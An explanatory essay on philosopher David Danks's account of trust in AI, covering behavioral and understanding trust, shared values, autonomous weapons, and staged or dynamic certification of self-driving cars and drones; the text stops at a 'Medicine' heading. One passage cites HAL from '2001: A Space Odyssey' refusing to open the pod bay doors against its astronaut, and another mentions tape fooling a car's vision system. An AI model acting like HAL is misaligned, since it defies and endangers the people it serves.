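# David Danks on Trust and the Value of Trustworthy AI

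## What trust means, and where Danks writes about it

David Danks is a philosopher and cognitive scientist who has written since 2016 about when people can trust artificial intelligence (AI) and what that trust would consist of. Governments, armies and technology companies all demand AI that people can trust, but those who demand it may want quite different things. A driver using a route planner may want only correct directions. A patient may want to know what counts as a good result in a program that recommends treatments, and whether the patient would agree. Danks thinks that AI can be trustworthy in more than one way, and that the right way depends on the user's goals and how the user interacts with the system.

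The demand became prominent around 2019. In April of that year, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. *Trustworthy AI*, a later article with a special interest in medicine, says the guidelines are perhaps the document most responsible for the concept's prominence. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and held that people will enjoy the full benefits of the technology only if they can trust it. *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), an article in the journal *Trames*, complains that the guidelines do not explain what trust is or how anyone might build and keep it, even though everyone seems to share the aim of building it.

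Trust in AI was also under discussion in the United States. In April 2019, Defense One (2019), an American defense news site, ran a commentary on the Pentagon's AI spending that warned that the military could not integrate the technology without also investing in trust. In November, computer scientists held a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, on the trustworthiness of AI models and data, and Buettner, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) edited its proceedings, *AAAI FSS-19*. The definition of trustworthy AI has remained unsettled since. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, found an apparent consensus that AI should be trustworthy but much less clarity about what that involves. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, describes trustworthy AI as a policy goal worldwide that still lacks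 an agreed definition. It argues that people with different worldviews understand the word "trust" differently, so no technical refinement will resolve the disagreement.

### Trust and reliance

The trustor is the one who trusts, and the trustee is the person or thing trusted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey of the philosophical literature, trusting someone requires the trustor to accept some vulnerability and to rely on the trustee's competence and willingness to do the thing in question. Trust is usually limited to certain matters, so a person might trust a plumber with the pipes but not with the children.

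Vulnerability here means exposure to loss if the trustee fails. A trustor can reduce that exposure by watching or constraining the trustee, but past some point these controls replace trust. LaRosa and Danks (2018), in *Impacts on Trust of Healthcare AI*, define trust as the trustor making herself vulnerable because of what she expects of the trustee's likely actions, intentions or capabilities. Kuipers (2018), writing about robots for computer scientists, uses a very similar definition, in which trust is an intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations.

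Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, and either can exist without the other. A person with good evidence may justifiably trust someone who turns out not to deserve it. The distinction matters for AI because an advertising campaign could raise public trust in a product without improving it. Hasselbalch, who sat on the EU expert group, and Søe wrote that society must rebuild trust in digital technology, but not superficially. They argued that companies have to change their practices, and that ethics, human rights and data protection law have to apply to a system from its first design.

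Most philosophers also distinguish trust from mere reliance. Relying on something means planning on it happening, which a person can do despite having doubts. Someone whose alarm clock fails is disappointed and may be late for work, but the clock has not betrayed them. Annette Baier, whose work shaped much of the modern philosophical debate, held that trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, or at least let down. Some cases don't fit this test neatly. Parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting trouble but hoping the gesture will teach responsibility, seem to trust without being open to betrayal in the usual way. The test works well for ordinary trust, but philosophers disagree about what explains it.

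Baier's explanation is that the trustor relies on the trustee's goodwill, expecting the trustee to act out of care for the trustor or for what the trustor has handed over. On her account, feeling betrayed is the fitting response when that care proves absent. Critics reply that people trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Others object that a person may be reliably benevolent and still lack the values that trust seems to need. Some philosophers have therefore included an expectation of shared values, norms or interests in their accounts of trust, and a similar idea appears in Danks's later work.

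On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it, whatever their motive. The commitment may be explicit or implicit, and may simply come with a job. In Hawley's example, her partner has come to rely on her to cook dinner every night. If she has never taken that on, and he knows it, he has no grounds for feeling betrayed when she doesn't cook. Andrew Kirton objects with a case in which someone trusts others to go against their commitment. After a sinking, a sailor in the water trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers kept to their duty, and the sailor felt betrayed.

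Other theories make no distinction between trust and reliance. On these "risk-assessment" views, to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low and to rely on them accordingly. Part of what Danks calls trust would count as trust on these views but not on Baier's. LaRosa and Danks count a driver's confidence that the car will start in the morning, because it always has, as a genuine type of trust. Baier would call it reliance, like our reliance on an alarm clock. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) show why this disagreement matters in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. If trust is only a well-founded belief about how the trustee will perform, "trustworthy AI" seems to mean only "reliable AI". If trust requires motives or goodwill, critics argue, calling an AI system trustworthy is a category error. Any account of trustworthy AI, including Danks's,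 has to avoid both problems.

### From causal learning to trust

Danks came to the subject from the study of causal reasoning. He earned his first degree at Princeton in 1996 and a doctorate in philosophy at the University of California, San Diego, in 2001, according to the Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *David Danks*. Much of his research concerns how people work out what causes what, and how a computer might do the same. UC San Diego's *David Danks* credits him with several new algorithms for causal discovery, which infer from data which variables influence others. According to the United Nations University's *David Danks*, his book *Unifying the Mind* (2014) develops a single model of complex human cognition. The book uses graphical models, which are networks whose links represent how variables depend on one another. Some of this background carries over into his papers on trust, which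 examine what a trustor knows about the mechanism behind a trustee's behavior and how far that knowledge applies in new situations.

He wrote most of them at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, records in *Dr. David Danks* that he was L. L. Thurstone Professor of Philosophy and Psychology there, head of the philosophy department, and chief ethicist of a university center on technology and society. In 2017 he became an Andrew Carnegie Fellow with the project "Trust in an Age of Autonomous Technologies", according to *David Danks* by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation separate from the university.

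Danks moved to UC San Diego in 2021, with a post split evenly between philosophy and the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute, as Leiter Reports' *Danks, Harrell from Carnegie-Mellon to UC San Diego* (2021) had announced that January. The Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Foundation-funded professorship brings leading AI ethics and philosophy scholar to UVA* (2025) announced his appointment to a chair in philosophy, artificial intelligence and data science at the University of Virginia, subject to approval by the university's board. It also mentioned his service on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. He started at Virginia in January 2026, with tenure in both the philosophy department and the School of Data Science, according to Leiter Reports' *Danks from UC San Diego to Virginia* (2026). He was teaching a course on data ethics that spring, according to The Cavalier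 Daily's *David Danks — professor of AI ethics and philosophy — arrives at the University* (2026).

### The texts on trust

Danks's account of trust is spread across an essay, two papers, two talks and some interviews. He has not written a book on trust. The University of Virginia School of Data Science lists him as having two books on AI under contract, an introduction to AI and philosophy with Mara Harrell and a study of AI and security with Daniel Trusilo.

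Danks wrote the essay first, at the end of 2016, for The Conversation, a website on which academics address general readers. Phys.org reprinted it in January as *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* (2017). Uber had just put self-driving cars on the streets of Danks's city, and the first death in a crash involving an autonomous vehicle had also happened in 2016. Danks separates trust that comes from knowing what something will do from trust that comes from knowing why it does it. He defines an autonomous system as one that, unlike an automatic system, makes substantive decisions or plans of its own, and so can act in ways its users did not expect. The essay reports no data and its argument is compressed, but it contains most of the themes of his later work.

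Two papers from 2018 contain most of the detail. In *Trust but Verify*, published in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Heather Roff and Danks ask whether soldiers could trust an autonomous weapon. At nineteen pages, it is the longest of the texts. Their undated slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, set out an earlier version in terms of "thin" and "thick" trust, and give a 2015 US Air Force report as an example of how not to think about the problem. The article is also cited outside philosophy, in *Principles into Practice*, a British teaching card on military ethics that discusses how operators might come to trust such weapons.

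The other 2018 paper, by Emily LaRosa and Danks, is about how AI may affect the trust between patients and their doctors. Although it takes up only pages 210 to 215 of a conference volume, it has the most exact definitions that Danks has published on the subject, including an explanation of how a person's role, such as that of doctor, can give others a reason to trust. The paper is conceptual, and LaRosa and Danks write that whether a given diagnostic system would strengthen or weaken patients' trust on balance is an empirical matter.

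"The Value of Trustworthy AI" has the title that best fits the whole project, but it is the shortest of these texts. Danks gave it as an invited talk at the 2019 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in Honolulu, a meeting of computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers. The printed entry takes up at most two pages, 521 and 522, of the *Proceedings of the 2019 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (Conitzer, Hadfield and Vallor 2019). In an abstract of about 150 words on the AIES website, Danks states that there are several kinds of trustworthiness, and that the appropriate kind is arguably the main thing to want from an AI system. The organizers describe the talk in one sentence of their preface to the volume, which library catalogs list as *AIES'19* (2019). They write that Danks explored the philosophical and psychological conditions for trustworthy AI, and why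 the notion matters for policy and public action.

For practical purposes, only an abstract of the talk survives. A reader who wants the reasoning has to reconstruct it from the 2018 papers, which are about military and medical AI rather than AI in general. Danks gave the talk in January 2019, and the expert group didn't adopt the EU guidelines until April, so he was responding to calls for trustworthy AI that were already common, not to the guidelines.

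The second talk, *Trust, AI, and (Societal) Values* (Danks, 2021), is also available only as an abstract. Danks gave it at a summit on responsible machine learning at UC Santa Barbara. He emphasizes the trustor's values more than in the earlier work and extends the account from individuals to groups, asking what it would take for a whole medical community, and not just one doctor, to trust a diagnostic system. He promises an answer but doesn't give it in the abstract.

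The interviews fill some gaps, but they are informal and deserve less weight than the papers. The most useful is Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, from Danks's years at Carnegie Mellon, in which Danks describes autonomous weapons as systems whose functioning the person deploying them cannot entirely know or predict. SparkDialog's *From Self-Driving Cars to Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a podcast episode from the same period, compares trust in AI with trust in a washing machine and in another person. The emphasis had shifted toward users by Personal AI's *The Future of Responsible AI* (2024), published on the AI company's website. Asked there to define responsible AI, Danks spoke of systems that genuinely support the values, needs and interests of the people who use them. The Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Foundation-funded professor explores who's responsible when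 AI gets it wrong* (April 2026) announced a question-and-answer piece from Virginia on a related question, who should answer for an AI system's mistakes.

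## Two kinds of trust, and why trustworthiness matters

LaRosa and Danks define trust without specifying where the trustor's expectations come from. A patient may expect an operation to go well because the surgeon's last two hundred went well, or because the patient knows how the surgeon thinks about risk. Danks builds his account on this difference between knowing what a trustee will do and knowing why they will do it.

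### Behavioral trust and understanding trust

In behavioral trust, the trustor predicts what the trustee will do in familiar situations, usually from what the trustee has done before, and doesn't need to know what produces the behavior. In his 2016 essay, Danks gives the example of his own computer, which he trusts because he knows how it will function, including when it will break down. He stops trusting it if it starts to surprise him. Known faults don't rule out behavioral trust, presumably because a user can plan around them. LaRosa and Danks think that this kind of trust generally suits machines, and also people who know little about each other, such as the players in a game-theory experiment. It gives both sides enough to coordinate.

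Understanding trust is trust based on knowing why the trustee acts. With a close friend, that means knowing the friend's beliefs, desires, values and intentions. Danks says that his wife sometimes surprises him, but he trusts her because he understands her values and personality. In the essay he calls this interpersonal trust, and in the slides on weapons Roff and Danks call it both "cognitive" and "thick". LaRosa and Danks accept that a person can have understanding trust in an artifact, but say it is far more common between people. People have what psychologists call a theory of mind, the ability to explain what others do by what they believe and value.

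A trustor can have either kind of trust without the other, or both at once. A driver may trust a car to start because it has started every morning for years, even if the driver knows nothing about engines. Someone may also understand a friend well but be unable to predict what the friend will do tomorrow, because the friend's values could lead to several different choices.

The main advantage of trust based on understanding is that it extends to new situations. Suppose a courier has delivered a firm's parcels on time for five years, and then a flood closes the main road. The firm can't tell from her record whether she will turn back, wait, or try the mountain road. A customer who knows that she cares more about undamaged parcels than about punctuality can expect her to wait, because the courier's priorities cause her behavior and remain the same when the circumstances change.

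The advantage has limits. In a flood, the courier may find that she cares most about her own safety, and a customer relying on what he knew of her priorities would then predict her behavior wrongly. A long record from very varied conditions also leaves fewer new situations. LaRosa and Danks are right that behavioral trust gives no basis for generalizing to truly novel situations, but novelty comes in degrees, so the size of the advantage depends largely on how often a trustee will meet something unlike anything in its record.

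### Trust through roles

People often trust a stranger because of the stranger's job. LaRosa and Danks give the example of a mechanic at the local garage, whom customers trust because they assume the garage wouldn't employ her if she lacked the skills. LaRosa and Danks treat this role-based trust as a way of arriving at behavioral or understanding trust, not as a third kind. Which of the two people arrive at depends on what defines the role. A garbage collector's role is largely to pick up the trash every Wednesday, so residents can predict the pickup but learn nothing about the collector's values.

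Skills and knowledge define a doctor's role, and certain values come with it. A new patient can assume that the doctor understands human physiology, puts the patient's health above her own preferences, and intends to improve it as best she can. The patient therefore has some understanding trust at the first appointment, before knowing the doctor's record. Later meetings can strengthen that trust if the two talk openly about treatment, or weaken it if the doctor keeps ignoring what the patient wants. Hawley's account, on which a commitment may come with a job, would explain some of the same cases.

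When roles change, the trust that depends on them also changes. LaRosa and Danks describe an older, paternalistic model in which patients took it for granted that the doctor knew best and left decisions to her. From the late 1980s, partly because of the AIDS pandemic, patients in the West began to take part in decisions about their care. They stopped assuming that a doctor already knew their values, so doctors had to ask. Today, a doctor who fails to find out what a patient cares about risks losing trust that earlier doctors would have had automatically.

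### The argument from autonomy

Danks argues that passengers in a self-driving car need more than behavioral trust, even though the car is a machine. He reasons that people use autonomous systems, rather than merely automatic ones, partly because an autonomous system may find a justified course of action that they didn't expect. His example is AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo won the second game partly through a move that, according to Danks, was right but that no human player would ever make.

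Surprises like this weaken behavioral trust even when they turn out well, because a person who couldn't have predicted the move can't base their trust in the program on such predictions. Danks concludes that strong trust based on predictability alone is arguably possible only with automatic systems.

But people do trust other people who surprise them. A patient lets a surgeon remove a tumor, and Danks's wife doesn't know exactly how he will drive but trusts him to drive safely because she knows how he reasons at the wheel. If passengers could trust a self-driving car this way, its surprises would matter much less.

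People acquire this trust by a method that works badly on machines. They constantly infer other people's beliefs and desires from what those people do, mostly without noticing, and they assume that others think roughly as they do. That assumption is fair among humans, but Danks writes that machine learning had made enormous gains over the previous two decades precisely because researchers didn't require their systems to work as humans do. He imagines a ball rolling into the road. Most drivers slow down at once in case a child is running after it, and passengers in an autonomous car would expect the car to get ready to stop. The car's software might register only an obstacle and steer around it at full speed, which could put a child in danger. Since passengers are likely to misread a car's reasons in this way, Danks concludes that they can't acquire understanding trust just by watching it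 drive.

So the flexible decision-making that makes the cars valuable also makes them hard to trust. Roff and Danks similarly conclude that more autonomy in weapons brings less trust, at least for the near future. Danks mentions a possible solution for cars, which is to give them human-like psychological features so that people could interpret them correctly. He adds that this would require a massive change in how engineers were developing them.

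The step from surprise to the loss of behavioral trust is the most doubtful, because it depends on what the trustor needs to predict. Spectators couldn't foresee AlphaGo's moves, but after a few games they could reasonably predict that it would win. Likewise, a passenger needs to know that the car will arrive without hitting anyone, but not which lane it will take. Danks seems to accept something like this when he tells Increment that what matters is predictability with regard to what the user intended. A system could then earn behavioral trust for its results even if its individual actions remained surprising.

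This reply works better for Go than for driving. Every game of Go has the same rules and a clear winner, so past wins are good evidence of how a system will do in the next game. Situations that no record covers keep arising on the road, and people disagree about what good driving involves. In UC San Diego's *How Trustworthy is AI?* (2025), Danks says that AI will continue to struggle where it isn't clear what counts as success. In those cases it is hard to compile a record of good results, and a trustor has more need to know the system's priorities.

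The essay describes the systems of 2016, which solved narrow problems. Danks has since repeated and extended its claim about surprise. In a talk covered by UC San Diego's *Creating AI That Helps, Not Harms*, after ChatGPT became popular, he treated the idea that AI should be predictable as a myth and asked, "If we know what AI should do, why would we use it?" In UC San Diego's *AI Creeps Closer to Human Agency*, he says that developers are building systems that act in the world with no human in between, and that the technology is "approaching real agency". In April 2026, in the University of Virginia's *Q&A*, he described systems that increasingly act in surprising and novel ways without direct prompting.

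The claim that people misread machines needs more updating. A chatbot learns from human writing and, unlike AlphaGo, can give reasons in plain English. Its users have more evidence to judge it by than a passenger watching a car, but they may also be quicker to assume that its stated reasons produced its answer.

### Several kinds of trustworthiness

In his 2019 talk, Danks turned from trust to trustworthiness. He complains in the abstract on the AIES website that calls for "AI that we can trust" rarely make clear what trustworthiness is or what value it provides. He argues that there are several kinds of trustworthiness, suited to different goals and ways of interacting with the AI, and that the appropriate kind is arguably the main thing to want.

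Danks doesn't list the kinds in the abstract, but the 2018 papers suggest at least two. A system might be predictable enough for behavioral trust or intelligible enough for understanding trust. On this reconstruction, if a doctor decides when to use a robot that stitches cuts, the robot mainly has to be predictable. A program that chooses the treatment that best balances a patient's interests also has to be intelligible, because nobody can list in advance all the cases it will face.

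When Danks says that trustworthiness is the main thing to want from AI, he is including accuracy, because a diagnostic program that is usually wrong isn't trustworthy for diagnosis. He probably means that people should want accuracy, explanations and other such qualities because they make a system worth trusting for the purpose at hand, and to the extent that they do.

Danks told Increment that prediction, explanation, transparency and reproducibility are valuable because people need that information to trust a system in surprising or novel circumstances. He added that it is very hard to know whether a system will do the right thing without understanding what it prioritizes. In a 2018 interview with the technology news site GeekWire, he called explainable AI "a bit of a missed target" and said the right target is trustworthy AI. He said he trusts his car in lots of ways even though he doesn't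 understand how it works. The two interviews are consistent if explanation matters most in situations that a system's track record doesn't cover, which are rare for an ordinary car.

Danks also makes a practical case for trust in GeekWire. He says that people adopt technology they trust and tolerate its occasional failures. But a product can get these benefits by winning trust it doesn't deserve, so this argument supports the 2019 thesis less directly than it seems to.

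Explanation doesn't guarantee trustworthiness either. Danks's example is HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which can explain to the astronaut Dave why it won't open the pod bay doors. Even if Dave understood HAL's reasons perfectly, he would be foolish to trust it, because its priorities are so bad for him.

### Understanding values and sharing them

Knowing a trustee's values is therefore different from sharing them, where sharing means that the trustee gives weight to what the trustor cares about. LaRosa and Danks give the example of a patient who takes lithium for bipolar disorder. According to their paper, such patients need weekly blood tests because lithium can build up to harmful levels, but many find the tests burdensome and would rather skip them. A doctor who insists on the tests is right about what the patient needs, but even if he knows exactly why she insists,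 the patient will judge that she has the wrong values and may trust her less.

Patients may not anticipate such a conflict. LaRosa and Danks cite psychological research on how people project their own values onto others when they have no evidence to the contrary. A patient may therefore assume that his doctor shares his values. Both want what is in his best interests, but they may not notice that they mean different things by it. Asking the doctor "what would you do?" and accepting the answer without further thought doesn't help, since her answer may depend on preferences that he doesn't have.

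A machine can have values in the modest sense of priorities its designers build in, though some philosophers deny that machines have motives at all. Danks gave GeekWire the example of a self-driving car in a 25-mile-per-hour zone where everyone else is doing 45. The safest speed is about 40, so the designers have to choose whether the car breaks the law or drives less safely. A passenger could know which option the designers chose and wish they had chosen differently.

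Imagine a cancer scanner whose designers count a missed cancer as 10 times worse than a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a scan has probability *p* of showing cancer, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from flagging it and 10*p* from not flagging it. The scanner therefore flags a scan when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Now imagine a patient who dreads unnecessary biopsies and counts a missed cancer as only twice as bad as a false alarm. By her values, the scanner should flag a scan only when 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 1/3.

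Her scan comes back at 15%. With the designers' ratio, the expected loss is 1.5 if the scan is left unflagged and 0.85 if it is flagged, so the scanner flags it. With her own ratio, the losses are 0.3 and 0.85, so it shouldn't be flagged. If she knows the designers' ratio, she can predict and explain the flag and still disagree with it.

She might not have found this out from experience. The scanner's flags depart from her wishes only for scans between 9% and 33%, so if all her earlier scans had come back at 2%, its record would have matched her wishes. A more accurate scanner would put fewer patients in that range but would not change how the two errors are weighted. How much the difference matters depends on how she uses the machine. She can apply her own ratio to the 15% if she only wants the probability, but if a flag leads straight to a biopsy, she needs a scanner that gives weight to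 her values. This fits Danks's claim that the right kind of trustworthiness depends on goals and modes of interaction.

Danks comes closest to requiring shared values in his 2024 interview with Personal AI. He wants good reason to think an AI will do what he would do if he had its time, energy and knowledge, and that it acts on his behalf and not just a company's. He favors systems that each user can adjust to their own priorities, which for the scanner would mean letting the patient set the ratio.

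By this standard, whether the doctor is trustworthy in insisting on the tests depends on why the lithium patient skips them. If he doesn't know the danger, she meets the standard, because he would choose differently if he knew what she knows. If he knows the danger and still puts convenience first, she fails it, although her advice may be sound. Trustworthiness, at least in medicine, must therefore involve more than doing what the trustor would have done.

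People's values may also shift as they use AI. Weinberg (2026), in *Philosopher Among New AI2050 Senior Fellows*, reports that Danks has won a three-year, $1 million fellowship to study what he calls "human-AI value coevolution". Earlier technologies changed what people value, according to the project description, and AI systems now learn from their users, so each side is likely to change the other. This complicates the idea of shared values, because an AI could come to match its user's values by gradually changing them, and the user's initial objections might have been right.

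### Trust by whole communities

In his 2021 talk, Danks extends the account from single doctors to a medical community. It isn't obvious that a community trusts a system just because each member does. Suppose half the doctors in a hospital accept the scanner's ratio of 10 and the other half prefer 2, so no single threshold suits them all. If each doctor sets their own, they may all trust the scanner, but two patients with identical scans can get different answers depending on who treats them. If the hospital instead agrees on one ratio, some doctors will work with priorities they don't share, though they might accept them because they think the hospital decided fairly. That would be a kind of trust that doesn't require everyone to have the same values, but Danks doesn't say in the abstract whether he would count it as community trust.

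The problem is harder in triage, the sorting of casualties when there are too many to treat at once. Danks also works on the ethics and policy of using AI to support triage, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The patients' interests compete, so no system can do what every patient would have chosen. But people can still ask whether, as a community, they would accept the system's priorities.

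*Trustworthy AI in an Untrustworthy World* (Danks, 2026), the summary of a lecture for a school in Portugal, focuses on this kind of conflict. Danks objects that almost all work on trustworthy or responsible AI assumes a largely cooperative world, whereas people often compete and their values and goals often clash. For example, the scanner's manufacturer might worry more about lawsuits over missed cancers than about unnecessary biopsies, and so set the ratio at 10.

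## What the account asks of designers, testers and regulators

If people can trust an autonomous system only if they know something about its priorities, somebody has to supply that knowledge. Danks and his coauthors have considered who should supply it for weapons, cars and medical AI. Most of their proposals are about how institutions train people and how they test and approve systems, rather than how to write the software.

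### Weapons

Roff and Danks focus on weapons that pick and attack targets without a human operator, respond to changes in the situation, and plan beyond the immediate goal. In their slides, they judge that such weapons will probably exist in the near future.

Soldiers need only behavioral trust in ordinary equipment. If a truck stalls, the cause is mechanical, and the driver doesn't need to know it as long as the truck is reliable. But soldiers also need to know how their comrades think, because battlefields change quickly and training can't cover every situation. An autonomous weapon can do something new even in a familiar situation, so soldiers can't treat it like a truck. It also has no human beliefs or desires, so they will probably misread it if they treat it like a comrade. In the abstract of their article, Roff and Danks conclude that the ways armies buy, train with and deploy weapons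 give soldiers no way to trust an autonomous one.

Their doubt about predictability still has support. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that developers train modern machine-learning systems instead of programming them, and that nobody can reliably predict how these systems will behave outside the conditions of their training. Older automated systems also caused tragic accidents, but investigators could reconstruct the systems' logic afterwards. ARI is especially worried about proposals to extend autonomous targeting from air defense to cities and ground operations, where conditions vary far more.

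Roff and Danks propose three changes, which the slides only outline. One is a specialist handler, like the soldiers who work with military dogs. Over months of work with one weapon, the handler would presumably learn what it prioritizes and how it tends to go wrong. The rest of the unit could then have role-based trust, relying on the handler's judgment as they would on a medic's. The comparison with dogs is imperfect because a software update could make the handler's experience out of date overnight, while a dog's temperament is fairly stable.

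Another change is to train the weapon with the full unit, at boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Every soldier would see how it reacts when a plan fails or a civilian walks into view. But repetition alone produces behavioral trust. To build understanding trust, the unit would also have to learn why the weapon acted as it did, perhaps by reviewing its records after each exercise.

Roff and Danks also want a new process for developing and acquiring the weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses. The process could show soldiers which situations the designers had in mind and how the designers ranked the risks. Roff and Danks suggest an army may need all three changes. This seems right, because a handler can't teach a unit about priorities that the manufacturer never disclosed.

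An army could accept much of this without accepting Danks's account of trust. RUSI, a British defense institute, defines trust in AI as expectations about the AI's behavior, without reference to intentions or morality. But it also holds that good performance isn't enough to secure trust, and that military organization, command structures and culture have to change.

Roff and Danks present deep trust as a requirement for using the weapons ethically, so on their view an army that can't achieve it shouldn't use them. This is relevant to a critic who might object that the three changes would make soldiers comfortable with weapons no army should have. In his interview with Increment, Danks adds the condition that a human must examine the weapon and its context before a mission starts and decide whether it should go ahead. He is wary of an off button that works during the mission, because the enemy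 would try very hard to press it.

Danks accepts that nobody may be able to recall the weapon after launch. This is a serious limitation for loitering weapons, which can wait over an area for long periods. A commander who checks a street at noon can't know who will be there at six. Danks also mentions that a few pieces of tape can make a car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and he expects adversaries to look for similar tricks against weapons.

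A decision before launch therefore protects people best on short missions in places the commander can observe. Danks seems to agree, since he told Increment that he didn't expect militaries would soon be able to trust weapons for long periods in environments they don't control. He thinks AI developers are good at building systems that work in a particular context, but that the systems are often bad at working out which context they are in. The condition also leaves open whether states should ban such weapons, because a commander could decide carefully and still launch a weapon that ought to be illegal.

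### Cars that passengers can read

In his essay on autonomous technologies, Danks considers changing the car instead of training people. He imagines that customers or society might insist on human-like cars that passengers could interpret correctly. He writes that this would give "human-centered design" a whole new meaning.

The change would be expensive because engineers would need new algorithms, and they could no longer choose their methods for performance alone. A car that reasoned like a person might also drive worse than one that didn't. If so, many passengers would reasonably choose a car that crashes less over one they understand.

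Engineers could more easily make the car act as if it reasoned like a person, for example by adding a rule that it brakes whenever a ball rolls into the road. Passengers would probably conclude that the car expects a child to follow, and so expect it to brake for a runaway kite too. If the rule covers only balls, they would be wrong about the kite, and more confident in their prediction than passengers in a car that seemed alien. Imitating human reactions therefore helps only if the car's processing also generalizes roughly as a person's reasoning would.

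### Approval in stages

Regulators can't wait for cars that everyone understands. In early 2017, Carnegie Mellon University reported that Danks and his colleague there, the philosopher Alex John London, had proposed another approach. London pointed out that governments regulate a vehicle's mechanical systems and license its driver, but have nothing comparable for a car that drives itself.

London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why neither driving tests nor performance standards work for autonomous vehicles as they do for ordinary ones. A driving test can be short and simple because examiners assume that a person who passes can cope with other roads, which they can't assume about a machine. Performance standards, such as a maximum braking distance, work only when regulators can specify the conditions in advance or a human makes sure that conditions are suitable.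 With adaptive cruise control, the driver still decides whether the road is suitable, but an autonomous car takes over that decision. To write a standard for it, regulators would have to know which contexts the car might meet, how it can tell them apart, and how quickly it recovers from mistaking one for another.

London and Danks compare this with what doctors know about a new drug, which may work well without anyone knowing exactly when or why. They recommend that an agency similar to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve autonomous cars in stages. In early-phase testing, developers use simulations and closed tracks to find where the car fails. Transitional testing takes place on real roads under close control, starting in easy conditions and moving to harder ones. In confirmatory testing, the car operates where it is meant to be used, at first supervised by trained engineers,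 while the agency monitors its reliability.

The agency would approve a combination of hardware, software and the conditions that the developers assume. London and Danks give the example of a delivery truck that carries packages on controlled roads from an airport to a few depots. If the company wanted the same truck to deliver to any address in a city, the agency would have to evaluate it again, even if the code hadn't changed.

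This is why London and Danks put little weight on claims such as two million miles without an accident. Suppose that only 2,000 of those miles were in snow, and that the car crashes on average once every 10,000 miles in snow. The expected number of crashes in snow is 0.2, so even a car this dangerous in snow has a chance of about *e*<sup>−0.2</sup>, or 82%, of having none there. If the company then moves to a city where a quarter of the driving is in snow, it should expect about 50 crashes in snow over the next two million miles.

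The agency could compel companies to disclose their data, while keeping trade secrets confidential, and could order changes to cars it had already approved. London and Danks argue that this would support trust, because the agency would learn roughly why a car performs as it does. Passengers wouldn't learn this themselves. They would have role-based trust in the agency, much as patients trust a doctor partly because of her license. That trust would be misplaced if the industry came to control the agency, a risk London and Danks acknowledge. They also expect political resistance, since the costs would fall on a few developers while the benefits would be spread across the public.

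London and Danks take an ethical objection more seriously. People in a drug trial consent to it, but other drivers and pedestrians never agreed to share the road with an experiment. London and Danks reply that some learning has to happen on real roads under any system, and that an agency with the power to stop a test protects the public better than the existing arrangements. This reply is persuasive if self-driving cars are going to be on the roads anyway. It is weaker as a reason for allowing them there, because that decision depends on how many lives they would eventually save.

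### Revising approval as evidence comes in

Software can change every week after approval, while a drug's molecule stays the same. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), including Danks, adapt staged approval to this problem. They propose that regulators certify pairs of uses and contexts, and revise the list as they learn more. Regulators may send a system back to the laboratory if something unexpected happens on the street. The process also covers design decisions, which are easiest to change before anyone has built anything.

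Bakirtzis and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection, and could come down on a delivery robot moving around below. They model this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description in which each choice leads to possible next states with certain probabilities. They leave open the probability of losing the connection at each step (*p*₁) and the probability of regaining it (*p*₂). The drone must not crash into the robot before reaching its goal, and a program computes the flight policy most likely to meet this requirement for different values of *p*₁ and *p*₂.

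If the designers assume that the two probabilities are equal, the model gives a success rate of at least about 93%. If later tests show that they differ, the designers have to rerun the analysis with two unknowns. A regulator might allow flights only where *p*₁ is at most 0.15. The drone could meet that limit in a suburb but not in a city, where concrete buildings block the signal. The company could fit a better radio, or the city could put up more signal towers. If the drone can land on rooftops, it can avoid the robot whatever the probabilities are, but it may wait so long for a clear path that battery life becomes a problem.

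The calculation doesn't show whether 93% is good enough. Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods can't translate people's values and acceptable risks into a model. They therefore use confirmatory testing to look for malfunctions and for differences between the values a system implements and those its users expect. They write that many apparent failures of autonomous systems occur when a system works properly, but by a definition of success that differs from its users'. The cancer scanner that flags a 15% risk against a patient's wishes would fail in this way, and an accuracy test wouldn't detect it.

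A later chapter by Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella, Danks and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, describes a drone that regulators first allow over the countryside by day, and then at night or over denser areas if it performs well. They could withdraw permission if its performance declined or a new risk appeared. According to the chapter, simulators don't yet reproduce pedestrians well enough, developers can rarely express community values in purely technical terms, and laws may not define good behavior precisely enough for anyone to test it. Without progress on such problems, Bakirtzis and colleagues warn, dynamic certification could become a checklist that amounts to deploying a system and watching what happens.

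The approach suits a drone better than a general-purpose chatbot, which has too many combinations of use and context to certify each one. A regulator would have to group them, and a group such as "medical advice" contains both trivial questions and questions where a wrong answer could be fatal. Danks and Daniel Trusilo address a related difficulty in a forthcoming paper, listed by the University of Virginia School of Data Science, on moral responsibility for AI with many uses and on which of those uses someone could reasonably foresee.

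### Medicine

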